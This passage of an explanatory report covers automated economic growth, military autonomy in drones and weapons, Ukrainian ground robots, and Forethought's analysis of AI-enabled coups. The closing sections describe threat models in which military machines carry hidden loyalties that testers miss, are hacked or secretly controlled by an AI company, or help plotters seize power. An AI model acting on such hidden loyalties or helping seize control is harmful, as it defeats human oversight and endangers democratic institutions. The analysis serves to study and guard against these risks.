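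Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten this by a factor of two to four, and that the gains from running factories day and night would outweigh the cost of labour. They again get about a year or less. But US manufacturing output includes a lot of food and medicine, which can't be turned into factories, and it excludes the power stations that factories need, which require much more capital for each dollar of value they add. The note's overall conclusion is more cautious than either calculation, with initial doubling times of a few years.

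Growth would then speed up as production became cheaper. In the economy as a whole, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production, and Forethought guesses that robot costs will halve with every one to five. Suppose the first doubling takes two years, and the doubling time halves whenever costs do. Nine doublings, which would produce about 500 times as many robots, would take 4 years if costs halved with every doubling, 10.5 years if they halved with every third, and 14 years if they halved with every fifth.

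Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the eventual limit on how fast robots could multiply. In good conditions, a rat population can double in about six weeks and a fruit fly population in days, so they conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. Animals show that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but they are weak evidence about how fast a whole industrial system could copy itself, because rats eat food that other organisms have made and don't need chip factories to reproduce.

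### An economy with two industries

An invented economy with two industries shows how Binder estimates growth from input-output tables. It has 100 identical machines. Some make steel, and the others use steel to make more machines:

- To make one new machine a year, the factory needs two tonnes of steel and half of one machine's working time.
- To make one tonne of steel a year, the steelworks needs a quarter of one machine's working time.

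If the owners put 50 machines in each industry, the steelworks makes 200 tonnes a year, exactly enough for the 100 machines the factory can build, so the stock of machines doubles in a year. If they put 80 machines in the factory and 20 in the steelworks, the steelworks makes only 80 tonnes, enough for 40 new machines. The economy grows fastest when the steelworks makes as much steel as the factory can use.

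Binder looks for the same balance among all 402 industries in the US government's tables for 2017, with robots and chips in place of workers. Using the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the highest possible growth rate, he finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, and that tables for other advanced economies give comparable results.

Robots and chips make up so little of the total that even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly change this growth rate. A robot's price therefore matters much less in Binder's calculation than in the payback calculation. Its durability also matters much less, because replacing robots ten times as often costs about as much as paying ten times the price.

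Economies grow much more slowly today because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. More factories would also be useless without workers to staff them. Binder calculates that an automated economy reinvesting only half its output would double every 20 months.

Construction delays slow growth less than one might expect, because the machines already in service keep producing. In the two-industry example, if every new machine stands idle for a year while builders finish the plant around it, growth settles at about 62% a year.

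| Wait before a new machine starts work | Time for the stock to double |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| 1 year | 17 months |
| 2 years | 22 months |
| 4 years | 30 months |

*Long-run doubling times in the invented two-industry economy.*

When Binder adds realistic construction delays to the full calculation, the economy still doubles in well under two years.

The method has a good record in ordinary conditions. Its inventor, Wassily Leontief, used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. But the economy of 1950 resembled the one he had measured. Binder's economy has no workers and makes few consumer goods, so fixed recipes from 2017 are a less reliable guide. Binder considers them conservative, because engineers designed those methods around human workers and would find better ones for machines. However,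 his result is the fastest growth that the 2017 methods allow, and a real economy would grow more slowly whenever its industries were out of balance.

### The first doubling

Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few robots, and it has too few of the machine tools needed to make more. Binder modelled a shift to robot production across a simplified set of 71 sectors, supposing that AGI arrived today. In the model, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

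Early in this boom, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and builders, so the prices of physical goods would rise. Idle factories would start up again, and Binder thinks they would plausibly employ more people than before.

Market forecasts, which presumably don't assume AGI, are far lower. In April 2026 IDC (2026) expected annual humanoid shipments to pass 510,000 by 2030, and by September it had raised the figure to 750,000. Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million, but its forecast of 90,000 for 2026 looks too high, since makers shipped only about 25,000 in the first half. Morgan Stanley forecasts 446,000 a year in China by 2030. That figure leaves out robots that companies build for their own use (Shanghai Stock Exchange, 2026), which could matter a great deal if robot makers put their own robots to work.

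Building tens of millions of robots would be within the scale of existing industry. The world builds about 90 million vehicles a year, and Binder says a humanoid uses broadly similar parts to a car: metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors.

### Parts, power and permits

However, Elon Musk has said that nearly all the components of Tesla's Optimus robot are new and have no existing supply chain, according to the Bulgarian news report *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (Таралеж). Chinese makers seem to have less trouble getting parts. The Shanghai Stock Exchange article credits China's deep supply base for key components with lowering costs. AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025, while Tesla shipped a few hundred at most.

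Input-output tables can easily miss such shortages, because each entry averages over a whole industry. A country's electrical industry may look large enough even though only a few plants make the right magnets. Compact robot motors usually rely on rare-earth magnets, most of which come from China. If a robot has 30 motorised joints, 20 million robots need 600 million motors. Engineers could switch to motors with weaker magnets, but those would have to be heavier to be as strong. Robots would also compete with data centres for chips, which are already scarce. New plants can relieve these shortages, but each takes a year or more to build, so the shortages are likely to delay the first doublings more than the later ones.

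Raw materials look like less of a problem. Binder finds that even large increases in the cost of mining would do little to slow growth, because mining accounts for only about 1% of output. Oil is the exception, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. At today's production costs, an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

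Permits could delay projects for longer than construction does. If planners took four years to approve every new mine, power line and factory, the doubling time in the two-industry example would rise from 12 months to 30. A refusal would stop a project altogether. Binder argues that an automated economy could go almost anywhere, so a state that refused would lose the business to its neighbour, and some country would always be tempted to accept. This seems right over decades, but in the first few years only a few countries would have the chips and machine tools to begin, so their governments could slow the expansion considerably.

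All these estimates also assume that machines can do nearly all the work and that people freed from other jobs can do the rest. Robots that can do only simple, repetitive work would start a much smaller boom, because most of the workers needed to build new factories would still be busy building other ones.

### Objections from economists and the robot industry

Binder says economists have mostly avoided the question by denying its premise. He cites a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI would add about 1% to US GDP over a decade. That estimate essentially assumed that AI would stay at its 2023 level, so it neither supports nor refutes a forecast about AGI.

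Other objections from economics do apply to an economy with AGI. One is cost disease, in which services that still need people become expensive compared with goods that machines make. Spending then shifts towards those services, and total growth looks slow even if factory output is growing fast. Binder accepts this but replies that it doesn't stop physical production from expanding, and he avoids converting his results into GDP because prices would change so much. His reply works for counting robots or shells, but because of cost disease, doubling physical output every year would not make people twice as rich every year.

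Many economists also think long-run growth depends on new ideas, which are getting harder to find. Binder answers that growth depends on new ideas only where nobody can manufacture workers. An economy that builds its own workforce can grow by making more of what it already knows how to make.

The robot industry's doubts are more practical. An IFR press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz lists unsettled safety standards, high training and maintenance costs, and the lack of a strong business case, especially in factories. The shipment figures support these doubts for present-day robots. With AGI, training costs should fall sharply because one capable controller could run many machines, and safety would be simpler in a factory with no people in it. Binder expects the technology to take a few years to spread, which he calls a rounding error when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or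 2050.

Whether owners would keep reinvesting is harder to predict. They would need customers for the extra goods or another reason to keep building. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is enough demand for three or four doublings. His main reason to expect growth beyond that is competition. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival, including weapons.

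## Autonomy in drones, aircraft and vessels

Many weapons, such as drones that crash into their targets, don't need to manipulate objects. These drones also don't need to survive their missions. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, but nearly all still have a human pilot.

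### Easier than housework, and harder

Aircraft meet few obstacles in open air, and their flight is much easier to simulate than the friction of a wet cup. They can also be expendable. Most of the small attack drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000, and their motors have to last for only one flight. A cheap weapon can be well worth building even if it fails one time in four, a failure rate that would make a household robot a nuisance.

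Military drones, aircraft and vessels are hard to automate because an enemy is trying to make them fail. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compares military drones with driverless taxis. Waymo has over 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, and the cars can carry bulky sensors and large batteries, yet they still need remote help at times. Nobody has comparable data from battlefields, which are full of smoke, dust and deliberate deception.

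Rare failures also matter more when there is an enemy. If a car's software misreads one scene in 1,000, such scenes turn up by chance and the failure rate stays at 0.1%. An enemy who learns what confuses a drone can recreate that scene every time, and the failure rate may approach 100% until somebody changes the software.

An aircraft may follow a route and land by itself while a person chooses everything it attacks. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects and engages targets without further human action once activated. Such weapons needn't be sophisticated, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) points out that they have existed for decades. One of its examples is the Israeli Harpy, which attacks radars. Detecting a radar's transmissions is much simpler than telling a soldier from a farmer.

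### Navigation without satellite signals

Most drones work out their position from satellite signals, which an enemy can jam or fake. Ukrainian firms have fielded two alternatives. Inertial navigation estimates position from the drone's own movements, but its errors add up. A system that misjudges speed by a tenth of a metre per second is 60 metres out after ten minutes. Visual navigation compares the camera's view with stored images of the ground. Steckler says it works best on aircraft that fly high enough to use satellite pictures. Small drones near the ground have no equivalent reference, and visual methods struggle in poor visibility and fast-changing surroundings. Combining several kinds of sensor works best, but each one adds weight and uses power, and small drones have the least capacity to spare for either.

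Even imperfect navigation can help a great deal. Steckler cites a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, getting three drones to their targets would take about 20 drones without AI assistance and four with it. The strikes were still imprecise, and a drone that reaches its target doesn't always destroy it.

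Drones can also avoid jamming without autonomy. A growing number of drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, so they don't need a radio link. A Ukrainian fibre-optic drone won the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition with 99.3 points out of 100, over ten points ahead of the runner-up. The judges also scored ease of use and speed of production, so the result doesn't show that cables work better than autonomy in general.

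### Recognising objects

Ukrainian firms have also fielded software that recognises targets. Steckler finds that vision models detect familiar kinds of military equipment and personnel reasonably well, but the best versions that can run on a small onboard computer do roughly 30% worse than those in laboratories. Telling a working tank from a wreck, or a combatant from a civilian, requires more understanding of context. Models that combine images with language-based reasoning might provide it, but they are still mostly limited to simulations and demonstrations, and they run too slowly on a drone's hardware.

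A high accuracy figure can be misleading when targets are rare. Suppose a drone passes over 1,000 vehicles, of which ten are military, and its software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will flag nine or ten military vehicles and about 50 civilian ones as targets, so roughly five out of six flagged vehicles will be civilian. The same software would misidentify far fewer civilian vehicles as targets at a known enemy position, where most vehicles are military. It can therefore help a pilot who has already found the enemy and still be unfit to search for targets alone.

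South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile can capture fixed targets without its operator, using software trained on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that these would make 3.7 to 9.25 hours of film, and question whether that is enough. The comparison is a little unfair, because neighbouring frames of a film are nearly identical, while developers can choose images for their variety. But the number of images doesn't show that the missile is reliable.

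AI systems remain seriously vulnerable to deception. In an exercise, US Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by somersaulting and hiding under cardboard boxes. Russian and Ukrainian forces use inflatable and plywood decoys, fake bunkers, and cloaks that hide body heat. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in August 2025 that AI was in use virtually everywhere but could make mistakes.

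### Keeping to a chosen target

Terminal guidance lets a drone continue towards a target that the pilot has already selected if jamming cuts the radio link near the end of a flight. The software only has to follow that target, so it needs much less understanding of the scene. Ukrainian forces use terminal guidance widely enough for it to be cheap. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, supplies guidance modules for $300 per drone. Another firm, TAF Drones, says its module also works against moving targets.

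When a drone only continues an attack its pilot has begun, the pilot has chosen the target. Wood and colleagues distinguish such drones from weapons that make the final selection within limits set by people, such as the American LRASM anti-ship missile, which can pick out a specific ship from a group. Both kinds can fail in similar ways. If the pilot selected a decoy, the drone will attack it, and if civilians arrive after the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack.

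Steckler notes that terminal guidance, like target recognition and backup navigation, is an old idea in American weapons, and that it has mainly become cheaper and more widely used. Terminal guidance hasn't made pilots unnecessary. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is still recruiting, because people outperform the available autonomous systems.

### Coordinating several machines

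Drones in a swarm share information and divide up the work. If ten drones each chose at random one of ten areas to search, they would miss about a third of the areas, but by communicating they could cover them all. This communication is another link that an enemy can jam. Steckler describes swarming as immature and says that swarms still operate under at least one pilot's control. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated". Wood and colleagues also ask what an armed drone should do when it loses contact with the rest, and warn that people may not understand a swarm's behaviour well enough to supervise it.

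Machines also have to work alongside people. In 2006 a US Army brigade in Iraq paired Apache helicopters with drones. Its commander told Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, that this raised mission success from 80% to as much as 95%. The Army later paired Apaches with the Shadow, a drone that took a long time to launch, couldn't fly in some of the weather that Apaches could handle, and gave already busy helicopter crews more to do. A squadron Steckler served in won an award partly for its commitment to the scheme, which the Army didn't abandon until 2025.

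### Deciding whether to attack

Machines already make this decision in narrow circumstances, such as when a missile homes in on a radar. In most other strikes, AI helps people decide. According to an official at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, computer vision raised the number of targets processed per day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude to the military's Maven system raised it to 5,000.

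If people checked 5,000 targets a day for five minutes each, the work would take about 417 hours a day, or roughly 52 people on eight-hour shifts. A large military could provide that many people, so it could require human checks and still target quickly, although five minutes may be too short to find out who is inside a building. Faster targeting doesn't necessarily win wars. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, but Steckler argues that the US struggled to achieve favourable strategic results through the bombing.

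The time people take to approve an attack depends heavily on the rules. Pilots reported waiting five minutes for clearance in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Autonomous weapons could avoid the wait, but so could less restrictive rules for crewed aircraft.

### Dogfights and uncrewed wingmen

Software has flown a real fighter aircraft in mock combat. In December 2022 the US Air Force and DARPA began testing AI pilots in the X-62A, a modified F-16. By September 2023 they had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That September the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. When DARPA announced the tests in April 2024, it said the safety pilots on board the X-62A didn't have to take over during the dogfights, but it did not say which side won.

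In 2025 Centaur, software from the German company Helsing, controlled a Saab Gripen E, supervised by a person on board, in mock combat against a Gripen flown by a human pilot. Helsing says Centaur can gain decades of virtual combat experience in 24 hours through reinforcement learning. This is plausible because engineers can simulate the aircraft's movements well, as they can with running robots, though they can be less sure of simulating what an enemy will do.

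In both sets of tests, people had already chosen the opponent and decided that the fight should take place. The tests provide good evidence that software can fly an aircraft in close combat, but almost none about whether it can choose targets.

Most uncrewed combat aircraft now in development, including Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, Turkey's Kizilelma and Anduril's YFQ-44A, are intended as wingmen that a person in another aircraft would direct. Commanders have more to keep track of when their wingmen are more numerous and capable, so Wood and colleagues expect pressure to reduce the human role as combat speeds up.

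Steckler thinks the computing power and sensors that large aircraft need for capable autonomy are probably within reach, but small, expendable drones still need significant breakthroughs in AI models, batteries and computing. Armed forces may therefore end up with many cheap drones that people control and far fewer large ones that fly themselves. The most autonomous machines would then be expensive to lose, which would weaken the argument that combat is easy to automate because the machines are expendable.

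An aircraft can also fly successfully years before it is ready for use. The US Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012 and flew it the following year, but did not clear it for operations until 2019. Accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to retire it.

### Vessels at sea

Uncrewed boats have also been central to the war between Russia and Ukraine, though most are far from autonomous. The sea has few obstacles, but software has to detect them. Austin Gray of Blue Water Autonomy, which builds uncrewed ships, told Steckler that such ships still detect whales and pods of dolphins less well than people do because there is too little training data.

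Gray also asks what happens if a seagull flies into an engine's air intake. A crew would clear out the remains, inspect the ship and make repairs, but an uncrewed ship has nobody to do this. Uncrewed ships on long voyages therefore face problems of manual work and maintenance that expendable drones avoid.

### Changing machines between battles

In *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, West, Keene and colleagues explain that military AI needs frequent updates because, like a robot's controller, it can fail in situations missing from its training data. An enemy will deliberately create such situations. They consider it unrealistic with current technology for machines to adapt during a fight, so West and colleagues want armed forces to update them between fights, ideally within 24 to 48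 hours of noticing something new.

West and colleagues give an example from mid-2022, when Russian forces adopted camouflage and decoys that confused the recognition software on Ukrainian drones. Volunteer technicians working with Ukrainian soldiers retrained the software on new images, and an update issued within days let the drones find Russian positions again. In a NATO exercise, jamming cut the control links to some robotic vehicles, and technicians fitted different communications equipment overnight. Improvised changes are risky because their quality may go unchecked and units can end up with incompatible versions. West and colleagues therefore propose a specialist unit to make the changes.

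They also say the Marines who fooled the camera wouldn't have had the same success on later days if someone had retrained it. Cardboard boxes might have stopped working, but the Marines could have tried something else. A model with broader understanding might infer without retraining that a moving box has a person inside, but today's small drones can't run such a model fast enough. Until they can, human pilots will keep the advantage of being able to adapt mid-flight.

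Frequent updates also make it harder to establish that a weapon is reliable. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect", in which fixing one fault creates others. When developers trained self-driving cars on data from crashes, the cars swerved so aggressively that they crashed more often. It takes roughly 3,000 realistic trials to show that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, and nobody can run those overnight. Ukraine has cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from 1–2 years to as little as two weeks. It accepts the risk because the drones are cheap, people control them, and soldiers can stop using a bad one. A weapon that chose its own targets could do much more harm before anyone stopped it.

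### Parts, factories and pilots

Armed forces also need these machines in huge numbers. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, launched in 2023, aimed to deliver several thousand autonomous systems by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds by then. Most were Switchblade drones, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled against jamming in Ukraine.

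Steckler considers components one of the hardest problems. The United States and its allies lead in advanced AI chips, but drones also need batteries, rare-earth minerals and large numbers of simpler chips. The United States relies heavily on China for these, or may soon. One drone maker says building in the United States is 100 times more expensive because of limits on Chinese parts. Labour also costs more there. A Ukrainian drone company pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns. Builders of uncrewed ships compete with data centres for the same engines.

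Production sometimes moves fast. SpektreWorks, an American company with possibly as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, and the drone was in combat less than a year later. It is unclear how many the company could make.

Training also takes time. The US Army's new course on small drones lasts three weeks, whereas Ukrainian soldiers say that pilots need about three months to become minimally effective. More autonomy should reduce the skill needed to fly each drone, but a much larger fleet would need more engineers, maintainers and mission planners.

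Steckler expects a major war to remove many political and bureaucratic obstacles but not the shortage of components. Ukraine's experience supports this view, since the country still depends on Chinese parts after years of trying to replace them. But a shortage of batteries or motors limits piloted drones as much as autonomous ones, so it helps explain why the United States has so few drones but not why people still fly them.

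On 30 September 2026, US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and provide autonomous machines for all the US armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command was still being set up in December.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense sets out its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack. A commander might exercise judgement by deciding when and where to launch a weapon that then finds its own target.

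The directive also requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use.

| Type of weapon | Senior review under the 2023 directive |
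|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous: attacks only targets an operator has selected | Not required |
| Defends a base with people in it, or a crewed vehicle or vessel, against objects such as incoming missiles, under an operator's supervision | Not required |
| Defends an uncrewed vehicle or vessel against objects, under an operator's supervision | Not required |
| Uses non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects | Not required |
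| Other autonomous weapons | Required twice |

These categories aren't based on technical difficulty. A system that shoots down missiles to defend a base doesn't need the review, even though the task can be very hard, whereas a crude weapon that attacked anything warm would need it.

Updates can also require a new review if they change the algorithms or expected countermeasures enough to take the weapon outside its original approval. This could make it hard to follow West and colleagues' recommendation to update weapons within 48 hours, unless the original approval allowed for routine retraining.

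The 2023 rules may already have changed. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

These rules don't show what machines can do. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review introduced in the directive's 2012 version. Developers may have had no weapons ready for review, built only exempt ones, or kept the reviews secret.

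Official statements are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to say that the speed of future war "may require" completely autonomous systems, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Yet the LRASM missile can already pick out a ship from a group. These claims are consistent if the Pentagon doesn't count the missile's software as AI, so we can't infer much from the official's statement about how much autonomy weapons already have.

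## Replacing ground troops, support crews and whole armed forces

Soldiers spend most of their time on tasks such as driving, digging, carrying loads, cooking, repairing vehicles and guarding prisoners, rather than attacking targets. In a modern army, support staff usually outnumber the people who fight. Software that can identify a ship or track a tank therefore replaces only a small part of an army.

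### An army as a set of jobs

Suppose an infantry company has to take a village and keep it for a month. The work includes at least eight kinds of job.

| Job | What a machine would have to do | Hardest part |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Drive over broken ground to a known place | Loading and unloading, unless people do it |
| Holding ground | Watch an area and fire at attackers | Telling attackers from everyone else; reloading and clearing jams |
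| Evacuating the wounded | Drive back with a person on board | Lifting an injured person and stopping the bleeding |
| Searching buildings | Climb stairs, open doors, shift furniture and rubble | Handling objects and judging threats while walls block the radio |
| Dealing with civilians and prisoners | Question, search, guard and feed people | Judging who is dangerous; handling people who resist |
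| Repair | Find faults and replace parts, often outdoors | Working on many kinds of equipment, partly by feel |
| Intelligence | Collect images and messages and interpret them | Working out what a deceptive enemy intends |
| Command | Set aims, divide up forces and change the plan | Judgement; getting orders through |

Repair depends most clearly on general manipulation. An army mechanic's work is much like replacing the failed pump in a factory, except that the mechanic may have to do it in mud, in the dark and under fire. Intelligence and command are mostly desk work, so an AGI could do much of both without a robot. It would still need working communications to receive reports and send orders to units.

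AI could help with the manual jobs sooner by directing people than by controlling robots. A soldier with a headset might follow its instructions for mending an unfamiliar gearbox or treating a wound. That would reduce the need for specialists, but the army would still need soldiers to do the work.

### Supply and evacuation in Ukraine

By late 2023 drones had made driving near the front in Ukraine extremely dangerous, so Ukrainian forces began sending food and ammunition forward on small wheeled and tracked robots. *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) cites a BBC report from November 2025 that robots were delivering up to 90% of supplies to front-line positions around Pokrovsk. Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, according to *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*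 (Kyiv Independent, 2026). The vast majority were simple supply runs.

A robot typically carries 200 to 300 kilograms, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026), a report on the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET. Even if every mission in October had been a full supply run, the robots would have moved only 200 to 300 tonnes a day, or 10 to 15 large lorryloads, along a front of more than 1,000 kilometres. Lorries presumably still bring most supplies most of the way, and robots replace drivers on the last, most dangerous stretch.

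The mission count leaves out failures. Units log successful missions and earn points to spend on equipment. The total therefore shows that brigades rely on the robots, but not how often a robot reaches its destination. The ministry contracted more than 22,000 ground robots during part of 2026. If all had been in service in October, each would have completed fewer than two missions that month, so many were probably still on order, in storage or already destroyed.

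People usually steer these robots by remote control, and the ministry says it still needs trained operators. Some robots have begun to drive themselves. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) reports a National Guard regiment's claim that one of its robots covered nearly 20 kilometres on a combat mission without an operator intervening. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser beforehand to build a 3D model, and the robot used cameras and other sensors to detect obstacles. The regiment still needed operators, but it says they can drive less and concentrate on mines and drone ambushes, and that the robot can keep going if its satellite link fails.

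Robots do much less of the work of evacuating wounded soldiers. UA.News puts their share of medical evacuations at no more than 0.3%. Artan, a special-operations unit of Ukraine's military intelligence service, says its robots evacuated 45 soldiers in the summer of 2026, delivered more than 41 tonnes of supplies and transported captured Russians. At 200 to 300 kilograms a load, those supplies would have taken roughly 140 to 205 trips. London Loves Business' *The machines taking the bullets* (2026) notes that Artan did not disclose how many vehicles took part or how many journeys they made, so nobody can calculate how often the vehicles survived.

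Driving a casualty or a prisoner away is also the easiest part of the job for a machine. These figures don't show that a robot can lift a man with a broken leg, put on a tourniquet or search a prisoner for a grenade.

### A machine gun with nobody beside it

Ukraine's Third Army Corps says that in late 2025 a single ground robot armed with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days with no soldiers alongside it.

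A person controlled the robot from a distance, so it was not autonomous. It needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, or about 22 times during the mission. Kirichenko doesn't say whether the robot drove back to its crew or the crew came to it, or how often Russian troops attacked the position.

The robot reduced the danger to soldiers, but it may not have saved much labour. If its cameras were watched day and night in eight-hour shifts, the job would have taken three operators, plus the people who reloaded and maintained the robot. If four soldiers would otherwise have held the position, the army would have needed about as many people with the robot as without it. One operator might be able to supervise several quiet positions, but this would work less well if they were all attacked at once.

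Holding a position with a gun is different from controlling a town. Kirichenko says soldiers still have to clear and hold ground when small groups of Russian troops slip into urban areas. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has said that robots already let the army move people away from the front, but that current technology can't replace those people at scale.

A humanoid robot could in principle use the stairs, doors and weapons that people use. But Figure's humanoids failed 44% of their trials when doing chores in unfamiliar homes, where they faced no opponent. Lee estimates that a humanoid's battery would last an hour or two, which would also rule out most patrols. If a company showed a humanoid carrying a rifle across a test range, that would be evidence that it could walk and perhaps aim, but little evidence that it could search a defended house.

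### Rulers who no longer need soldiers

If machines could do all the jobs in the table, a ruler would no longer need soldiers to agree to do them. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. A general who wants to overthrow an established democracy has to persuade troops who are loyal to its constitution, whereas machines trained to obey one person would not need persuading.

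Davidson and his co-authors assume AI far more capable than today's. For a given amount of computation, it has to surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattack. It also has to do physical work, including controlling robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. They say many researchers and industry leaders find it plausible that AI will surpass human experts within five or ten years. They acknowledge that robotics would have to advance significantly for robots to match people at every task. They therefore assume that robots will be capable of general physical manipulation, but give little reason to think this is close.

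However, not every kind of coup they describe needs all these abilities.

| Route to power | What the plotters would need |
|---|---|
| Open control of the army's machines | Autonomous weapons in wide use that put one leader's orders above the law |
| Secret control of the army's machines | Autonomous weapons in wide use, with a hidden loyalty that testers miss |
| Hacking | Autonomous weapons in wide use, and far better cyberattack abilities than anyone else |
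| A secret private force | AI that can design weapons, and factories that can build them without human workers |
| A conventional coup with AI advice | AI that is very good at strategy, persuasion or hacking, but no robot soldiers |

*Summarised from Forethought.*

The secret private force requires the most from robotics, because human factory workers could expose the plot. The other military routes require an army to have automated much of its fighting, but people could still build and repair the machines.

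### How small a loyal force could be

Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces did not intervene, so plotters don't need an army that could win a war. Davidson explains why a small force can be enough in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, using an argument from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight their own colleagues, so they try to join whichever side will win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and a few important buildings, announce that the generals support them, and win if nobody contradicts them.

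The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that two-thirds of an army ought to beat one-third. Davidson agreed, provided the two-thirds know they are all on the same side. If they don't, he thinks a tenth of the army could be enough. He applies the same reasoning to machines, saying a coup could succeed with 10% of them secretly loyal to the plotters if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

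80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, asked Davidson how many robots a coup would take. He guessed "maybe as few as just 10,000 drones", enough to seize key targets and intimidate key people. His guess assumes the AI is also very good at political strategy, such as building alliances and making the force look stronger than it is.

Ukraine uses up that many in little more than a day and has still not defeated the Russian army, so Davidson's number is plausible only for a coup that most of the armed forces don't resist.

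Plotters whose force is made up entirely of new machines might find it harder to discourage resistance. When plotters with human troops claim that other regiments have joined them, soldiers can't easily check. But if the only visible force is a company's drones, soldiers have less reason to think their colleagues are involved and may be more willing to fight. A president who already commands part of the official army would not have this problem.

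Small drones also can't handcuff a minister, search a ministry or run a prison. They might frighten people into obeying for a few days, but after that the plotters would need human supporters or more capable robots.

### Strikes, repairs and sabotage

Keeping power takes more cooperation than seizing it. Davidson told AXRP that a military government in Ghana faced such widespread discontent that it handed power back to a more democratic one. He also told 80,000 Hours that if the United States had automated only its military, a coup would cause an uproar and the country would stop functioning.

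Davidson gives two reasons why the plotters might win anyway. Obedient machines would fire on protesters, whereas human soldiers often refuse. AI and robots could also do the strikers' jobs. The second reason doesn't apply to a coup that happens before robots can do most physical work. But he also suggests that a million drones could follow people around and make sure they worked. Forced labour would need much less robotic skill than replacing the workers, though it would be harder to force good work out of a surgeon or a power engineer than out of someone digging a ditch.

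The machines also need looking after. Suppose a small drone can fly for half an hour on one battery. Keeping 1,000 of them in the air around the clock would take 48,000 flights a day, each with a charged battery. If changing each battery by hand took two minutes, the work would occupy about 200 people a day on eight-hour shifts. Automatic charging stations could replace many of these people, but somebody would still have to repair damaged drones and bring in parts.

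Forethought assumes that robots can replace manual labourers as well as soldiers, which would remove this dependence on ground crews. With less capable robots, ground crews would keep some of the power to refuse that soldiers have now. That power would matter most in a long struggle, because a ground crew's strike might come too late if the plotters won within a day.

Opponents might instead hack the machines or switch them off. Forethought expects hacking to favour the plotters if they alone have the best AI for finding software flaws, since they could disable some of the army's machines and take over others. It recommends a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons, under human control and independent of the AI's judgement. The switch would work only while its signal got through, and a plotter who gained control of the switch could shut down the machines defending the government.

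The variety of military equipment offers some protection against an AI company secretly taking control of it. Davidson told AXRP that robot soldiers replacing people one for one are "just a simplification". He expects hundreds of AI systems to control hundreds of kinds of equipment. To secretly control them all, a company would have to get its changes past military staff and contractors who already look for foreign sabotage, and he thinks this might be impossible.

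### Whether institutions would stop it

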